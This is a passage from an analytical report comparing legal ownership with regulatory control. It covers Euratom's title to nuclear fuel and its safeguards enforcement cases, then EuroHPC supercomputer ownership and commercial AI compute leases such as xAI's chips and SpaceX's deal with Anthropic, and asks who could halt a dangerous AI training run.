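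If the negotiators had overlooked ownership, British reactors could probably have kept running on fuel that Euratom owned, as they had since Britain joined in 1973. Overlooking safeguards would have caused trouble much sooner, because foreign governments might have stopped their companies from selling Britain more fuel.

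## Does Euratom's control come from its title or from its supply and safeguards rules?

Brexit suggests that most of Euratom's control comes from its rules, since ending the title was easy and replacing the safeguards was not. But Brexit was unusual, and the title might matter more in ordinary years. To find out, we can look at which powers the Supply Agency and the Commission use when somebody buys uranium or breaks a rule, and at material that falls under the same rules but doesn't belong to the Community.

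### The Supply Agency's power over contracts

On paper, the Supply Agency comes between every producer and every user of nuclear material in the Community. Under Article 57 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, producers must offer their material to the Agency before they use, transfer or store it. Under Article 60, users tell the Agency how much they need, for what purpose and at what price. The Agency compares orders with offers, announces its terms and, if supply falls short, divides the material in proportion to the orders. Only the Agency may conclude the contracts.

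The drafters expected uranium to be scarce. By the time the Agency opened in June 1960, it was plentiful, and companies had little use for a public body that matched buyers with sellers. The Agency therefore adopted a simplified procedure, which Mathijsen described a year later. Under this procedure, the Agency sets general conditions, and the buyer and seller negotiate a contract and send it to the Agency. If the Agency doesn't object within eight days, the contract counts as "concluded by the Agency".

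This left the Agency with information about each deal and a chance to refuse it. The Commission later told the European Court of Justice that any contract skipping this step was void. The French government, trying to show that the system was a formality, replied that the Agency had never used its power to reject a contract. Both statements come from the Court's summary of the arguments in *Case 7/71* (1971).

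The Agency used its power in a case that began in November 1993, when the German company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems submitted a contract to buy natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The Agency took so long that the company accused it of failing to act. It signed in January 1994, on condition that the uranium did not come, directly or indirectly, from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) describes these events. The Agency was deciding where a company could get natural uranium, which the Community does not own, so this power cannot have come from ownership.

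The Agency has much less say over what users do with the material. Article 52 forbids it to discriminate between users based on their intended use, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. Article 61 requires it to meet all orders unless there are legal or material obstacles. If a utility orders plutonium for a lawful reactor that the Commission thinks unwise, the Agency has to treat the order like any other.

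Other articles protect users. The Agency may choose the country of origin only if the terms are at least as good as those the user requested. If the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or can deliver only at an excessive price, the Commission must let users buy directly from abroad for a year. Anyone affected by the Agency's use of its option or its contracting right can take the matter to the Commission, which has a month to decide. The European Court of Justice confirmed in *ENU v Commission* (1993) that if the Commission fails to decide, that person can go to court.

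The Agency may exercise its option on enriched uranium and plutonium to supply other users, store the material itself or export it. But Article 62 also leaves the material in the producer's possession so that the producer can use it for its own needs, store it with the Agency's permission, or pass it to certain connected companies. A power company that wants to use its plutonium in its own reactors therefore has a strong claim to keep it.

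### What safeguards check

The safeguards rules in Chapter 7 of the Treaty also let the operator choose how to use the material. Under Article 77, the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear materials from their intended uses "as declared by the users". Mathijsen called this check of the facts against the operator's declaration a "conformity-control".

The safeguards system started before the Supply Agency did. Plants began sending the Commission monthly reports on their stocks in June 1959, and the first inspections took place in early 1960. Article 78 requires anyone who operates a nuclear installation to describe its basic technical features to the Commission, and Article 79 requires them to keep records of its material. Regulations set out the details. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976), which applied until 2005, named as its particular legal basis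 Articles 77, 78, 79 and 81, which are all in the safeguards chapter.

The records allow inspectors to do something like a stocktaking in a shop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fuel plant starts a period with 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 600 and ships 580. Its books should then show 1,020 kilograms. If staff weigh everything and find only 1,017, the "material unaccounted for" is

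(1,000 + 600 − 580) − 1,017 = 3 kilograms.

The missing three kilograms might be a weighing error, dust in the pipes, an unrecorded shipment, or theft. To work out which, inspectors need good measurements and access to the plant. Article 81 gives them access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If an operator refuses and waiting for a court order would be dangerous, the Commission can itself order the inspection and get the approval of the Court's president afterwards.

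Two of the Commission's powers go beyond checking. It must approve the techniques that a plant uses to process spent fuel chemically, to the extent needed to meet the aims of safeguards. Under Article 80, it can also require operators to deposit surplus special fissile materials with the Agency or in another store that the Commission can supervise. The article covers material that operators have recovered or obtained as a by-product and are neither using nor ready to use, such as a stock of separated plutonium with no reactor to burn it.

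Article 80 obliges whoever stores material under compulsory deposit to return it "forthwith" when the operator asks, even though the deposit resembles an owner calling in its property. Presumably the operator must first have found a use for the material, since otherwise it could ask for the plutonium back the day after depositing it, but this condition is not explicit in the article. Either way, the Commission cannot keep the plutonium merely because it would prefer that nobody used it.

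### Which powers does the Commission use when an operator breaks the rules?

If a company infringes the safeguards chapter, Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions. In order of severity, these are a warning, the loss of special benefits such as financial aid, up to four months under outside administration, and the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The best-known case began on 8 May 1990 at the Advanced Nuclear Fuels plant in Lingen, in north-west Germany, when workers mistakenly put a pallet of containers outside, next to the store for empty ones, and forgot about it. The containers still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium material. Three days later another employee, who assumed the containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels with "empty" labels and sent them to the company's American parent. They went by lorry to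 Luxembourg, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to Richland, Washington, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium.

The Lingen company told the Commission the next day. In its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990*, the Commission accepted that the mistake was not deliberate but thought it too serious for a warning. It put the company under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. On those matters, the administrators could see every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff.

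This is probably as close as Euratom has come to running a nuclear company. The decision rests on Article 79, because the company had not recorded the movement of the uranium, and on the rule that operators must notify exports in advance, rather than on ownership. The European Commission did not determine who owned the three boxes, and ownership made no difference to the sanction. The plant regularly received material from its American parent, so some of it may have belonged to foreign customers rather than to the Community.

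The Commission also depended on others to carry out the sanction. The board of administrators needed the German government's agreement, which came in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission's *90/465/Euratom* (1990). The company challenged the decision in October. An appeal against an Article 83 sanction suspends it unless the European Court of Justice orders otherwise, so the Commission had to ask the Court for immediate enforcement. The Court granted this on 7 December in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), two weeks before the four months ran out. It helped that the company did not object to finishing the period.

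Three later decisions ended in warnings. At Dounreay, in the north of Scotland, a plant recovered uranium from scrap and ash, which are hard to measure because their exact contents are unknown. Inspectors pointed out unrecorded transfers twice in 1991. That November, a stocktaking found an unacceptably large gap between the books and the uranium in the plant, and the operator shut the plant down. A second count, after workers had washed out the equipment, reduced the gap considerably. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) found no sign of diversion and issued only a warning, partly because the plant was no longer running.

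In 2006 the European Commission warned the operator of Sellafield about its accounting and reporting. *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) states that the Commission did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. In 2021 the Commission warned a Portuguese research centre that had no reliable accounts and had not provided a complete technical description on time. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) gave the centre three months to report on what it had done to fix these problems.

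| Year | Operator | Main failure | Treaty articles infringed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels, Lingen | Undeclared export | 79 | Four months' administration |
| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | Poor measurements, unrecorded transfers | 79 | Warning |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group, Sellafield | Poor accounting and reporting | 79 | Warning |
| 2021 | National Nuclear Research Centre, Portugal | Late and incomplete declaration, unreliable accounts | 78 and 79 | Warning |

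None of the four published texts relies on the Community's ownership, and the Commission did not withdraw material in any of these cases. In the Lingen case, enriched uranium accidentally left the Community without authorisation. The Commission responded with a safeguards penalty, although Mathijsen had thought that Euratom's title would let it reclaim such material.

### France buys without the Agency

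The sanctions in Article 83 apply to breaches of the safeguards chapter. If a company breaks the supply rules, the Commission must ask the company's government to punish it under Article 145. That works badly when the government is behind the breach, as it was in France.

France treated the supply chapter as lapsed after 1964. In November 1965 the government told public and private French companies that the chapter no longer applied, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (1971). The French Atomic Energy Commission, the state body that ran much of the country's nuclear programme, then made its own deals. It bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from Germany, 116 kilograms of plutonium from an Italian utility and more plutonium from Canada, and it supplied about 2,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to its Italian counterpart.

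If the ordinary reading of Article 86 is right, the Community owned all of this material while it was in civil use in the member states. The Canadian plutonium became Community property on arrival, even though France had bought it in breach of the Treaty. The Community's title did not prevent the deals or reveal them.

Roemer wrote that the Commission learnt of the transactions from inspection reports, and the Court dated the inquiries mainly to 1968. France had stopped following the supply chapter, but inspectors still worked there under the safeguards chapter.

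The Commission wrote to the French body in April 1969, began formal proceedings in March 1970 and went to the Court a year later. It argued, among other things, that supply, supervision and ownership formed a "triptych", a set of three parts from which supply could not be removed. France answered that the safeguards chapter was "self-sufficient". The facts favoured France on this point, because inspectors had found the contracts without help from the supply system.

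The European Court of Justice still ruled against France in December 1971. It held that a state cannot take back powers it has given the Community unless the Treaty expressly allows this, and that the supply rules stayed binding even if the market had made them less necessary. The Court found breaches of the supply articles, including Articles 52, 57 and 64, but did not base its ruling on the ownership chapter.

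The ruling restored the Agency's legal position, but the Commission received only a declaration and an order that France pay the costs. The Commission had not asked for the plutonium, though as the owner it arguably had a good claim to it. One speculative explanation is that demanding it from France in the years after de Gaulle would have caused a political crisis.

### The same rules without the title

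These cases show which powers the Commission chose to use, but they don't prove that the title was useless, because it might have strengthened the Commission's position without appearing in a decision. A comparison with material the Community doesn't own is a better test.

Euratom controls natural uranium without owning it. Producers must offer it to the Agency, which has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for it. Operators must keep records of it, and inspectors may check them. Article 83 lets the Commission withdraw "source materials or special fissile materials" from a company that breaks the safeguards rules, so the Commission can take natural uranium from its owner as a penalty. This power cannot come from the Community's title, because it covers material that belongs to somebody else under national law.

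Under Article 75, the Community does not own enriched uranium processed in Europe for foreign customers, but the whole safeguards chapter still applies to it. This answers the possible objection that the drafters wanted title only over material more dangerous than natural uranium.

| Material in the Community | Does the Community own it? | Can inspectors check it? | Can the Commission require a deposit of surpluses? | Can the Commission withdraw it as a penalty? |
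|---|---|---|---|---|
| A utility's enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A utility's natural uranium | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A foreign customer's enriched uranium, here for processing | No | Yes | Yes, on the wording of Articles 75 and 80 | Yes, on the wording of Articles 75 and 83 |
| Material in military use under Article 84 | No | No | No | No |

The power to require a deposit is the only one in the table that covers enriched but not natural uranium. It depends on the type of material rather than on title, because Article 80 covers surplus enriched uranium whether or not the Community owns it. The third row shows this; without it, the power would appear to depend on title.

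Exports are harder to judge. Operators may export special fissile materials, which the Community owns, only through the Agency, while a producer of natural uranium can sell it abroad itself with the Commission's authorisation. But Article 75 exempts a foreign customer's material from both the supply chapter and the ownership chapter, so that case doesn't show which chapter is responsible for the stricter rule.

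Nobody can run the reverse test, of how much control title gives without inspection powers, because the Community owns no material that it cannot inspect. The Community's title ends where safeguards end, so that title does not cover material that a state is preparing for a weapon.

### How the United States gave up its title

The United States owned its civil nuclear fuel for nearly twenty years and then stopped, which allows a before-and-after comparison. *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a state monopoly over fissile material, along with licences and severe criminal penalties. A new Act in 1954 let private companies build reactors but kept the fuel in public ownership. Brush quotes its section 52, under which "all right, title and interest" in special nuclear material belonged to the United States.

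Companies leased their fuel from the government's Atomic Energy Commission. They paid an annual charge for using it and paid for what they burned. They also needed a licence to hold the material. The government therefore controlled the fuel both as its owner and as the regulator that issued the licence.

Government ownership had made sense when nearly all the material came from secret weapons plants and there was hardly any civil industry. By the early 1960s utilities were ordering large reactors, and supporters of private ownership argued that the government should not have to finance the utilities' fuel stocks. Cheap leases were a form of subsidy and made it hard to see what nuclear electricity really cost. On security, supporters mainly argued that the government could control the material without owning it, because licences already determined who could hold it and under what conditions.

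Congress agreed, and passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act in August 1964. Utilities could now buy their fuel, and from 1969 they could bring their own uranium to a government plant and pay only for enrichment. Leasing for commercial power reactors was due to end by mid-1973.

The Act removed the licence condition that title must always stay with the United States, but a company still needed a licence to receive, hold or transfer special nuclear material. Congress also kept a recapture power. If it declares a war or national emergency, the regulator may order special nuclear material to be taken back and must pay just compensation. This power is a condition of the licence, and it applies even to a company that owns its fuel outright.

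This is good evidence that a government can control nuclear fuel without owning it. It is weaker evidence that a government can do so without any control over supply, since for many years after 1964 the US government owned the country's only enrichment plants, and utilities that owned their fuel still had to rely on it for enrichment. The US government also gave up more practical power with its title than the Community would lose with its own, because it could set terms as the owner when it leased fuel, whereas Article 87 gives European operators an unlimited right of use.

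In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger system for the whole world. According to Freeman and Yaker (1958), in *Disarmament and Atomic Control*, these Baruch proposals drew on a plan for an international authority that would own fissile material and also hold and manage the dangerous plants itself.

### What the title may still add

Supporters of the title can point out that sanctions under Article 83 apply only to people who have infringed the safeguards chapter, while an owner can reclaim its property even from an innocent buyer. An appeal against a sanction also suspends it, but nothing in the Treaty gives an appeal that effect in an owner's ordinary lawsuit.

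The French purchases show how this might have worked. The Commission argued that a contract that bypassed the Agency was void. If so, the French body had not "properly" acquired the plutonium from Canada, as Article 87 requires, and the Community, as its owner, could have demanded it. If the same body had bought natural uranium in the same way, the Community would have had no such claim, because the uranium would probably have belonged to either the buyer or the Canadian seller.

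This difference is the best reason to think that the title has some value for control. The title helps the Community get material back after the ordinary rules have failed. But the Community has to bring its claim in a national court and rely on national police or officials to enforce the judgment. In the French case, that would have meant asking French courts to take plutonium from a French state body that was following its government's instructions.

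A second reply is that companies and governments may accept intrusive inspections because the inspectors are checking the Community's own property. The Court came close to this view in 1978 when it called ownership the legal foundation of the supply and safeguards systems. If the theory were right, there should be more resistance over natural uranium and foreign customers' material, which the Community does not own. The Treaty makes no allowance for that difference, and when the French government openly defied the Agency, it did so over plutonium and enriched uranium that the Community owned.

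The title also makes the withdrawal sanction legally simpler. The Community already owns enriched uranium, so ownership doesn't change when the Commission withdraws it. Natural uranium is somebody else's property, and a court may have to decide who owns it after a withdrawal. The operator would still have a claim to the value of withdrawn enriched uranium, so avoiding the ownership dispute would probably not save the Commission any money.

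### What the Agency relies on today

Recent descriptions of the Agency's work focus on contracts and markets. In the conference slides *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*, Hübel (2025) lists five roles: diversifying the sources of supply, concluding supply contracts, exercising the right of option, acknowledging contracts for services such as enrichment, and monitoring the market. The list doesn't mention ownership. Slides leave a lot out, but someone who considered the title a working tool would probably have included it. The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) likewise refers to the Agency's "legal prerogatives", its market analysis and its work with governments and industry.

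The Euratom Supply Agency's main concern now is dependence on a few suppliers, especially Russia. Four countries provided more than 83 percent of the natural uranium delivered to the European Union in 2025, and Russia still sent 2,346 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. In June 2026 the Agency's Advisory Committee decided to bring back its working group on security of supply, the Agency reported.

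Legal title does not help Euratom reduce European utilities' purchases from Russia. The Community never owns the natural uranium, and it becomes the owner of Russian enriched uranium just as it does of enriched uranium from anywhere else. If the Agency wants utilities to buy less from Russia, it has to use its power over their contracts, as it did with the German utility in 1994.

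## Who owns publicly shared computers today, and what does ownership give the owner?

Since 2018 a European Union body has been responsible for buying supercomputers that national computing centres house and run. AI companies separate ownership from possession in a similar way because chips are so expensive. A finance company may own the chips in a data centre, a second company may house and run them, and a third may train its models on them over the internet.

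### How EuroHPC buys and houses its machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a legal person with its seat in Luxembourg. Its members are the European Union, the participating states, and associations of companies and researchers. It works under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which lets it operate until the end of 2033. The Council amended this regulation in 2024 and again in January 2026, both times to add facilities for AI.

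A "hosting entity" in a member state, typically a national computing centre, runs each EuroHPC machine. It signs a hosting agreement with EuroHPC before EuroHPC starts buying the machine. The agreement must cover liability, quality of service, the accounting of computing time and the eventual transfer of title. A published draft for mid-range machines (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2022) sets out each side's general duties and their duties during and after the purchase. Disputes go to the Court of Justice, and the law of the host's country applies where Union law doesn't cover the matter.

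Under the 2021 rules, ownership depends on how powerful the machine is. EuroHPC buys and owns "high-end" supercomputers, which can perform at least 10^18 operations per second. The Union pays at most half of the purchase and operating costs, and the host's government, or a group of governments, pays the rest. EuroHPC co-owns "mid-range" machines with national authorities, for which the Union pays at most 35 percent.

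The regulation divides the computing time in proportion to what each side paid, regardless of who owns the machine. If the Union paid half the cost of a high-end supercomputer, EuroHPC gets half of the time, although it owns the whole machine. The host's government gets the other half, and if several governments contributed, they divide it among themselves. An ordinary owner could keep all the time or rent it out.

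The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's first hosting agreements covered eight machines. According to EUbusiness, three large ones were to go to computing centres in Barcelona, Finland and Italy, and EuroHPC was to co-own five smaller ones. EuroHPC gets 35 percent of the computing time on the smaller machines and up to 50 percent on the larger ones, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

EuroHPC's title is also temporary. EuroHPC may transfer a high-end machine to its host, sell it to somebody else or scrap it, but no earlier than five years after the machine passes its acceptance test. A host that takes over the machine must pay its remaining value. A standard clause in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* calculates that value by spreading the machine's cost evenly over five years. After five years the machine is worth nothing on paper, so the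 host may well get it for free. Euratom, by contrast, still owns nuclear fuel after an operator has used up most of its value.

### Who can refuse a project on a EuroHPC machine?

Some rules apply to all use of the machine, no matter whose time is being used. Use must focus on civilian applications and, except on machines built for industry, must be primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by small and medium-sized companies.

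EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the Union and the participating states, sets the conditions for using the Union's share of computing time. Users normally have to be in a member state or a country associated with the relevant EU programmes, though the Board can admit others. Experts review most applications. Most users have to share what they learn under open-science rules. Public-sector users pay nothing, while commercial users pay market prices and together may use no more than 20 percent of the Union's time on each machine.

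The Union can also ask for direct access in an emergency, or when it considers a project essential for its security and defence, and EuroHPC's executive director then has to grant it. This power does not depend on sole ownership, because it applies equally to machines that EuroHPC only co-owns. The rule is in an article on the Union's own share, so it is unclear whether the Union could use it to take time from the host's government.

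Suppose a laboratory wants to train an AI model that the Governing Board considers too dangerous. If the laboratory applies for the Union's share of computing time, the Board can refuse under its access rules. If the host's government offers the laboratory some of its own share, the Board could object that the project breaches the civilian-use rule or a condition already set for all users. But the regulation has no clause that lets the Board veto the project just because EuroHPC owns the machine.

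EuroHPC would also have trouble finding out about the project. By 31 January each year, the host must send the Board an audit report and data on how much computing time users received. EuroHPC must give the Commission's staff and the Court of Auditors access to its premises and information for their audits, and the EU's anti-fraud office may investigate on site. These checks are meant to protect public money, and an auditor could confirm that a university used 40,000 hours of computing time without learning what model it trained. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, check whether operators use nuclear material as they declared.

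EuroHPC has a better legal position than Euratom. Nuclear operators have an unlimited right of use under the Treaty, whereas a EuroHPC host only runs a machine that EuroHPC has entrusted to it. If the host wanted to use the machine in a way that neither the regulation nor the hosting agreement covered, such as renting out idle processors to mine cryptocurrency, EuroHPC could plausibly object as the owner. Its title gives it some residual authority over the host, but much less over the computing time that the regulation gives directly to the governments.

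### A year's computing time on DAEDALUS

Greece inaugurated the supercomputer DAEDALUS at Lavrio, south-east of Athens, on 19 October 2026. GRNET, the national research network, hosts it under an agreement with EuroHPC.

The table shows how the 2021 rules would divide a year of 8,760 hours if the machine never stopped. It uses the highest shares the rules allow, not DAEDALUS's actual budget. In the first column, EuroHPC co-owns the machine on mid-range terms and the Union has paid 35 percent. In the second, EuroHPC owns all of it on high-end terms and the Union has paid half.

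| Hours of the whole machine per year (illustrative) | Co-owned, Union pays 35% | Owned by EuroHPC, Union pays 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Union's time | 3,066 | 4,380 |
| Part of it open to commercial users, at most | 613 | 876 |
| Greece's time | 5,694 | 4,380 |

Full ownership would bring EuroHPC another 1,314 hours, but only because the Union would have paid more. If the Union had paid 35 percent of the cost of a machine that EuroHPC owned outright, it would still get only 3,066 hours.

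The cap on commercial use covers only about 7 percent of all the machine's hours in the first case and 10 percent in the second. It doesn't apply to Greece's time, where the main limit is the more general rule about research and public purposes.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The 2024 amendment created "AI factories", centres built around supercomputers suited to AI. It also allowed EuroHPC to open a new way for AI start-ups to get computing time (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The ownership model stayed the same. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is to buy and own the machines and entrust their operation to a host, according to a document on hosting them.

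The amendment of January 2026 departs from that model. It provides for "AI gigafactories", which are large enough to develop and run very large AI models. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the next generation of leading models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. Gigafactories are too expensive for the Union to buy alone, so a consortium that normally includes private companies has to provide most of the money. The European Commission planned to open the call for bids in the first quarter of 2026.

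The Union can support a gigafactory in one of two ways. It can pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, in which case EuroHPC owns a corresponding part for at least five years. Or it can commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value, which gives it no ownership of the infrastructure. One or more governments must match the Union's contribution, and the consortium covers the rest, along with all the operating costs.

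If the computing infrastructure costs €4 billion (an invented figure), the Union can contribute up to €680 million. The governments then have to add at least as much, which leaves up to €2.64 billion for the consortium. The Union gets computing time in proportion to its contribution, whether it buys part of the machine or only time on it.

The Union's control doesn't depend on the choice either. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that have contributed money. The consortium runs the facility, but needs this body's approval in advance for three things:

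- agreements that give users from outside the EU access, if they might raise concerns about the Union's security, autonomy or strategic interests;
- major changes to the gigafactory's finances, ownership or control, including moving critical equipment out of the Union;
- a significant change in its strategic purpose.

The hosting agreement must also let the Union scrutinise and control the gigafactory to protect the same interests. None of these provisions requires EuroHPC to own any of the chips.

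This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between title and contract, because the same regulation offers both for the same money. The owner's extra rights are mostly financial. If the consortium takes over EuroHPC's part at the end, the Union receives the remaining value as additional computing time. Title might also help if the consortium went bankrupt, because EuroHPC could claim its part of the equipment. A buyer of computing time might have only a claim for money, as the Brazilian company INB feared in the Nuexco case. Even then, 17 percent of a closely connected cluster would be hard to remove and not very useful elsewhere.

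The approval rules are also narrow. If a European company wants to train a risky model on the consortium's own time, none of the three points clearly applies. The public body would have to argue that the project changed the gigafactory's strategic purpose, or rely on another power in the hosting agreement.

Other parts of the 2026 amendment let EuroHPC allocate time on machines it doesn't own. Governments may give it some of their time on AI factories and gigafactories, which it can then offer mainly to start-ups and smaller companies. National facilities that match the performance of an existing EuroHPC machine can join its network without selling a stake. The newer facilities rely more on contracted access than the supercomputers of 2021 did, though AI factories still follow the older ownership model. This is probably because of cost, since the Union's maximum contribution to EuroHPC rose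 only from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion.

### The company that owns xAI's chips

Those who finance AI chips often want to own them, because the chips are the most valuable collateral a developer can offer. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the better-documented cases. It was built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

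*Musk's xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), a report by Investing.com, described a plan for Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Musk, to set up a special company with $7.5 billion from investors and $12.5 billion in loans. The company would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, which could buy them at the end of the lease. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public, xAI's subsidiaries have three leases with Valor for computing and related equipment, with payments totaling about $20.2 billion ($6.986 billion, $6.633 billion and $6.587 billion). The subsidiaries had paid about $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026.

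Valor has little involvement with the chips it owns. De la Maza's *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale* describes a $5.4 billion purchase of hardware that Valor's vehicle then leased to an xAI subsidiary on a "triple-net" basis, meaning that the subsidiary pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance as well as rent. If one of the three leases in the filing covers this hardware, the subsidiary will pay between 22 and 29 percent more than the purchase price over the term of that lease, which would make Valor's position much like a lender's.

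Valor's main power as owner is to take the chips back if the user stops paying, as American law normally allows for leased equipment. But SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has guaranteed the payments, so Valor could demand the money from the guarantor first. To repossess the chips, Valor would have to remove them from racks in a building that SpaceX controls and find somebody else with enough power and cooling to run them. Valor's own lenders may also have rights over the chips, as UBS did over uranium in the Nuexco case.

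SpaceX's description of the leases covers payments and guarantees, and doesn't mention any right for Valor to approve what xAI trains. A contract could include such a right, but a financier has little reason to ask for it. Valor earns the same rent whether the chips train a chatbot or a model for designing viruses, unless the project leads to a lawsuit or a ban that stops the payments. An order to halt training would put about $17 billion of future rent at risk.

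Valor does have some influence over SpaceX through its founder, Antonio Gracias. He sits on SpaceX's board and, through Valor's funds, may count as the holder of 7.3 percent of SpaceX's Class A shares. But Musk had about 85 percent of the votes in May 2026. Because he controls the company that holds Valor's chips, he has far more say than Valor over what runs on them.

### Renting compute without holding it

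Many AI developers neither own nor hold the chips they use. They load their software and data onto machines in somebody else's data centre and usually pay by the month or hour. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, did part of the training for its Composer model on Colossus 2, under an agreement that exchanged computing time for data and intellectual property instead of cash. Wccftech reports that Reflection, another AI developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million per month from July 2026 for chips there.

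Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a much larger customer and a direct competitor of xAI. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion per month until May 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to a passage from SpaceX's filing quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*. The chips Anthropic uses in Colossus 2 might include some that Valor owns. If so, one company would hold title to those chips, another would possess them, and a third would use them.

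After the deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. None of the other arrangements comes as close to giving the owner a veto over dangerous use. But the condition was not in the press release, and Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract, worth $15 billion a year, contained it. The programmer Simon Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and saw this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. If the condition is in the contract, a court might read it more narrowly than Musk would. Otherwise, SpaceX can't rely on a social media post to break the contract.

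SpaceX may not need the condition. Gizmodo quotes Musk describing the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The deal could still have an end date of May 2029, because a contract can run for years and allow both sides to leave early. Similarly, Google's deal with SpaceX covers about 110,000 chips at $920 million per month until June 2029, but Measured AI reports that either side may leave with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026.

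With a clause like that, SpaceX doesn't have to give a reason, let alone prove that anyone harmed humanity. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* pointed out that the short term would let SpaceX take back the capacity if it needed more for its own models. This power is a poor safeguard for the public because SpaceX, as a competitor, could use it for commercial reasons against a careful customer and leave a reckless one alone. SpaceX would also lose a great deal of rent each time it took back capacity.

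If the owner takes back its compute, a customer that has copied its trained model elsewhere still has the model and can move it to another data centre, if it can find one with room. The threat to take back compute is therefore strongest during training or when spare capacity is scarce.

### Export rules and remote users

American export controls were written for physical goods and fit remote rental poorly. A company that ships advanced chips to China generally needs a licence. If it instead keeps the chips in another country and lets a Chinese customer use them over the internet, no chip enters China. The US Commerce Department has long held that providing computing capacity this way is not in itself an export of the computer.

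The department does control some uses. In May 2025 it warned that cloud providers may need a licence if they know that a customer headquartered in China or certain other countries will train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access more generally.

Under the 2025 guidance, the provider's duty depends on who the customer is, what the customer intends to do and what the provider knows. The duty is the same whether the provider owns the chips or leases them from a firm like Valor. The EU's gigafactory rules are more direct, requiring the public governance body to approve sensitive agreements with foreign users before those users get access, even if no equipment leaves Europe.

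### Who could stop a training run?

The answer differs even between users of the same machine.

| Where the training takes place | Owner of the chips | Who holds them? | Who can stop the project, and on what basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end EuroHPC machine, on the Union's time | EuroHPC | National computing centre | EuroHPC's Governing Board, under its access rules |
| The same machine, on the host government's time | EuroHPC | National computing centre | The host's government, which allocates the time |
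| AI gigafactory, on the consortium's time | Consortium, possibly with a part for EuroHPC | Hosting entity | The consortium; the public governance body in the cases that need its approval |
| Chips that xAI leases for its own models | Valor | SpaceX | SpaceX; Valor probably only after a default |
| Compute that Anthropic rents | SpaceX or a company that leases to it | SpaceX | Anthropic; SpaceX by ending the contract |

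The first two rows cover the same machine with the same owner, but different bodies decide how it is used because the computing time belongs to different parties. Valor owns its chips outright but has less say over their ordinary use than the Governing Board has over the Union's time.

Possession matters most when somebody has to act quickly. SpaceX could disconnect a customer within minutes and argue about the contract afterwards, though it might have to pay damages. EuroHPC would have to ask the computing centre to stop a training run and, if the centre refused, go to the Court of Justice. The run might well be over before the Court ruled.

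## Would formal title to pooled compute give an international body control over its use?

EuroHPC owns supercomputers so that European researchers can use them, and Valor owns xAI's chips to earn rent from them. Neither took title in order to stop dangerous AI projects, but since 2023 researchers have proposed several international bodies that would have that aim. Some would own compute, and others would only host it or license its use.

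### Proposals to own, host or license compute

The most detailed ownership proposal is modeled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as an alternative model to the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, because advanced AI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

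Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan and a draft treaty for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would invest in the project and vote according to their equity. The United States would have 52 percent, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and the rest would go to other countries and investors. Members would ban training of the most advanced models outside the project. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the rest would be spread among the other founders.

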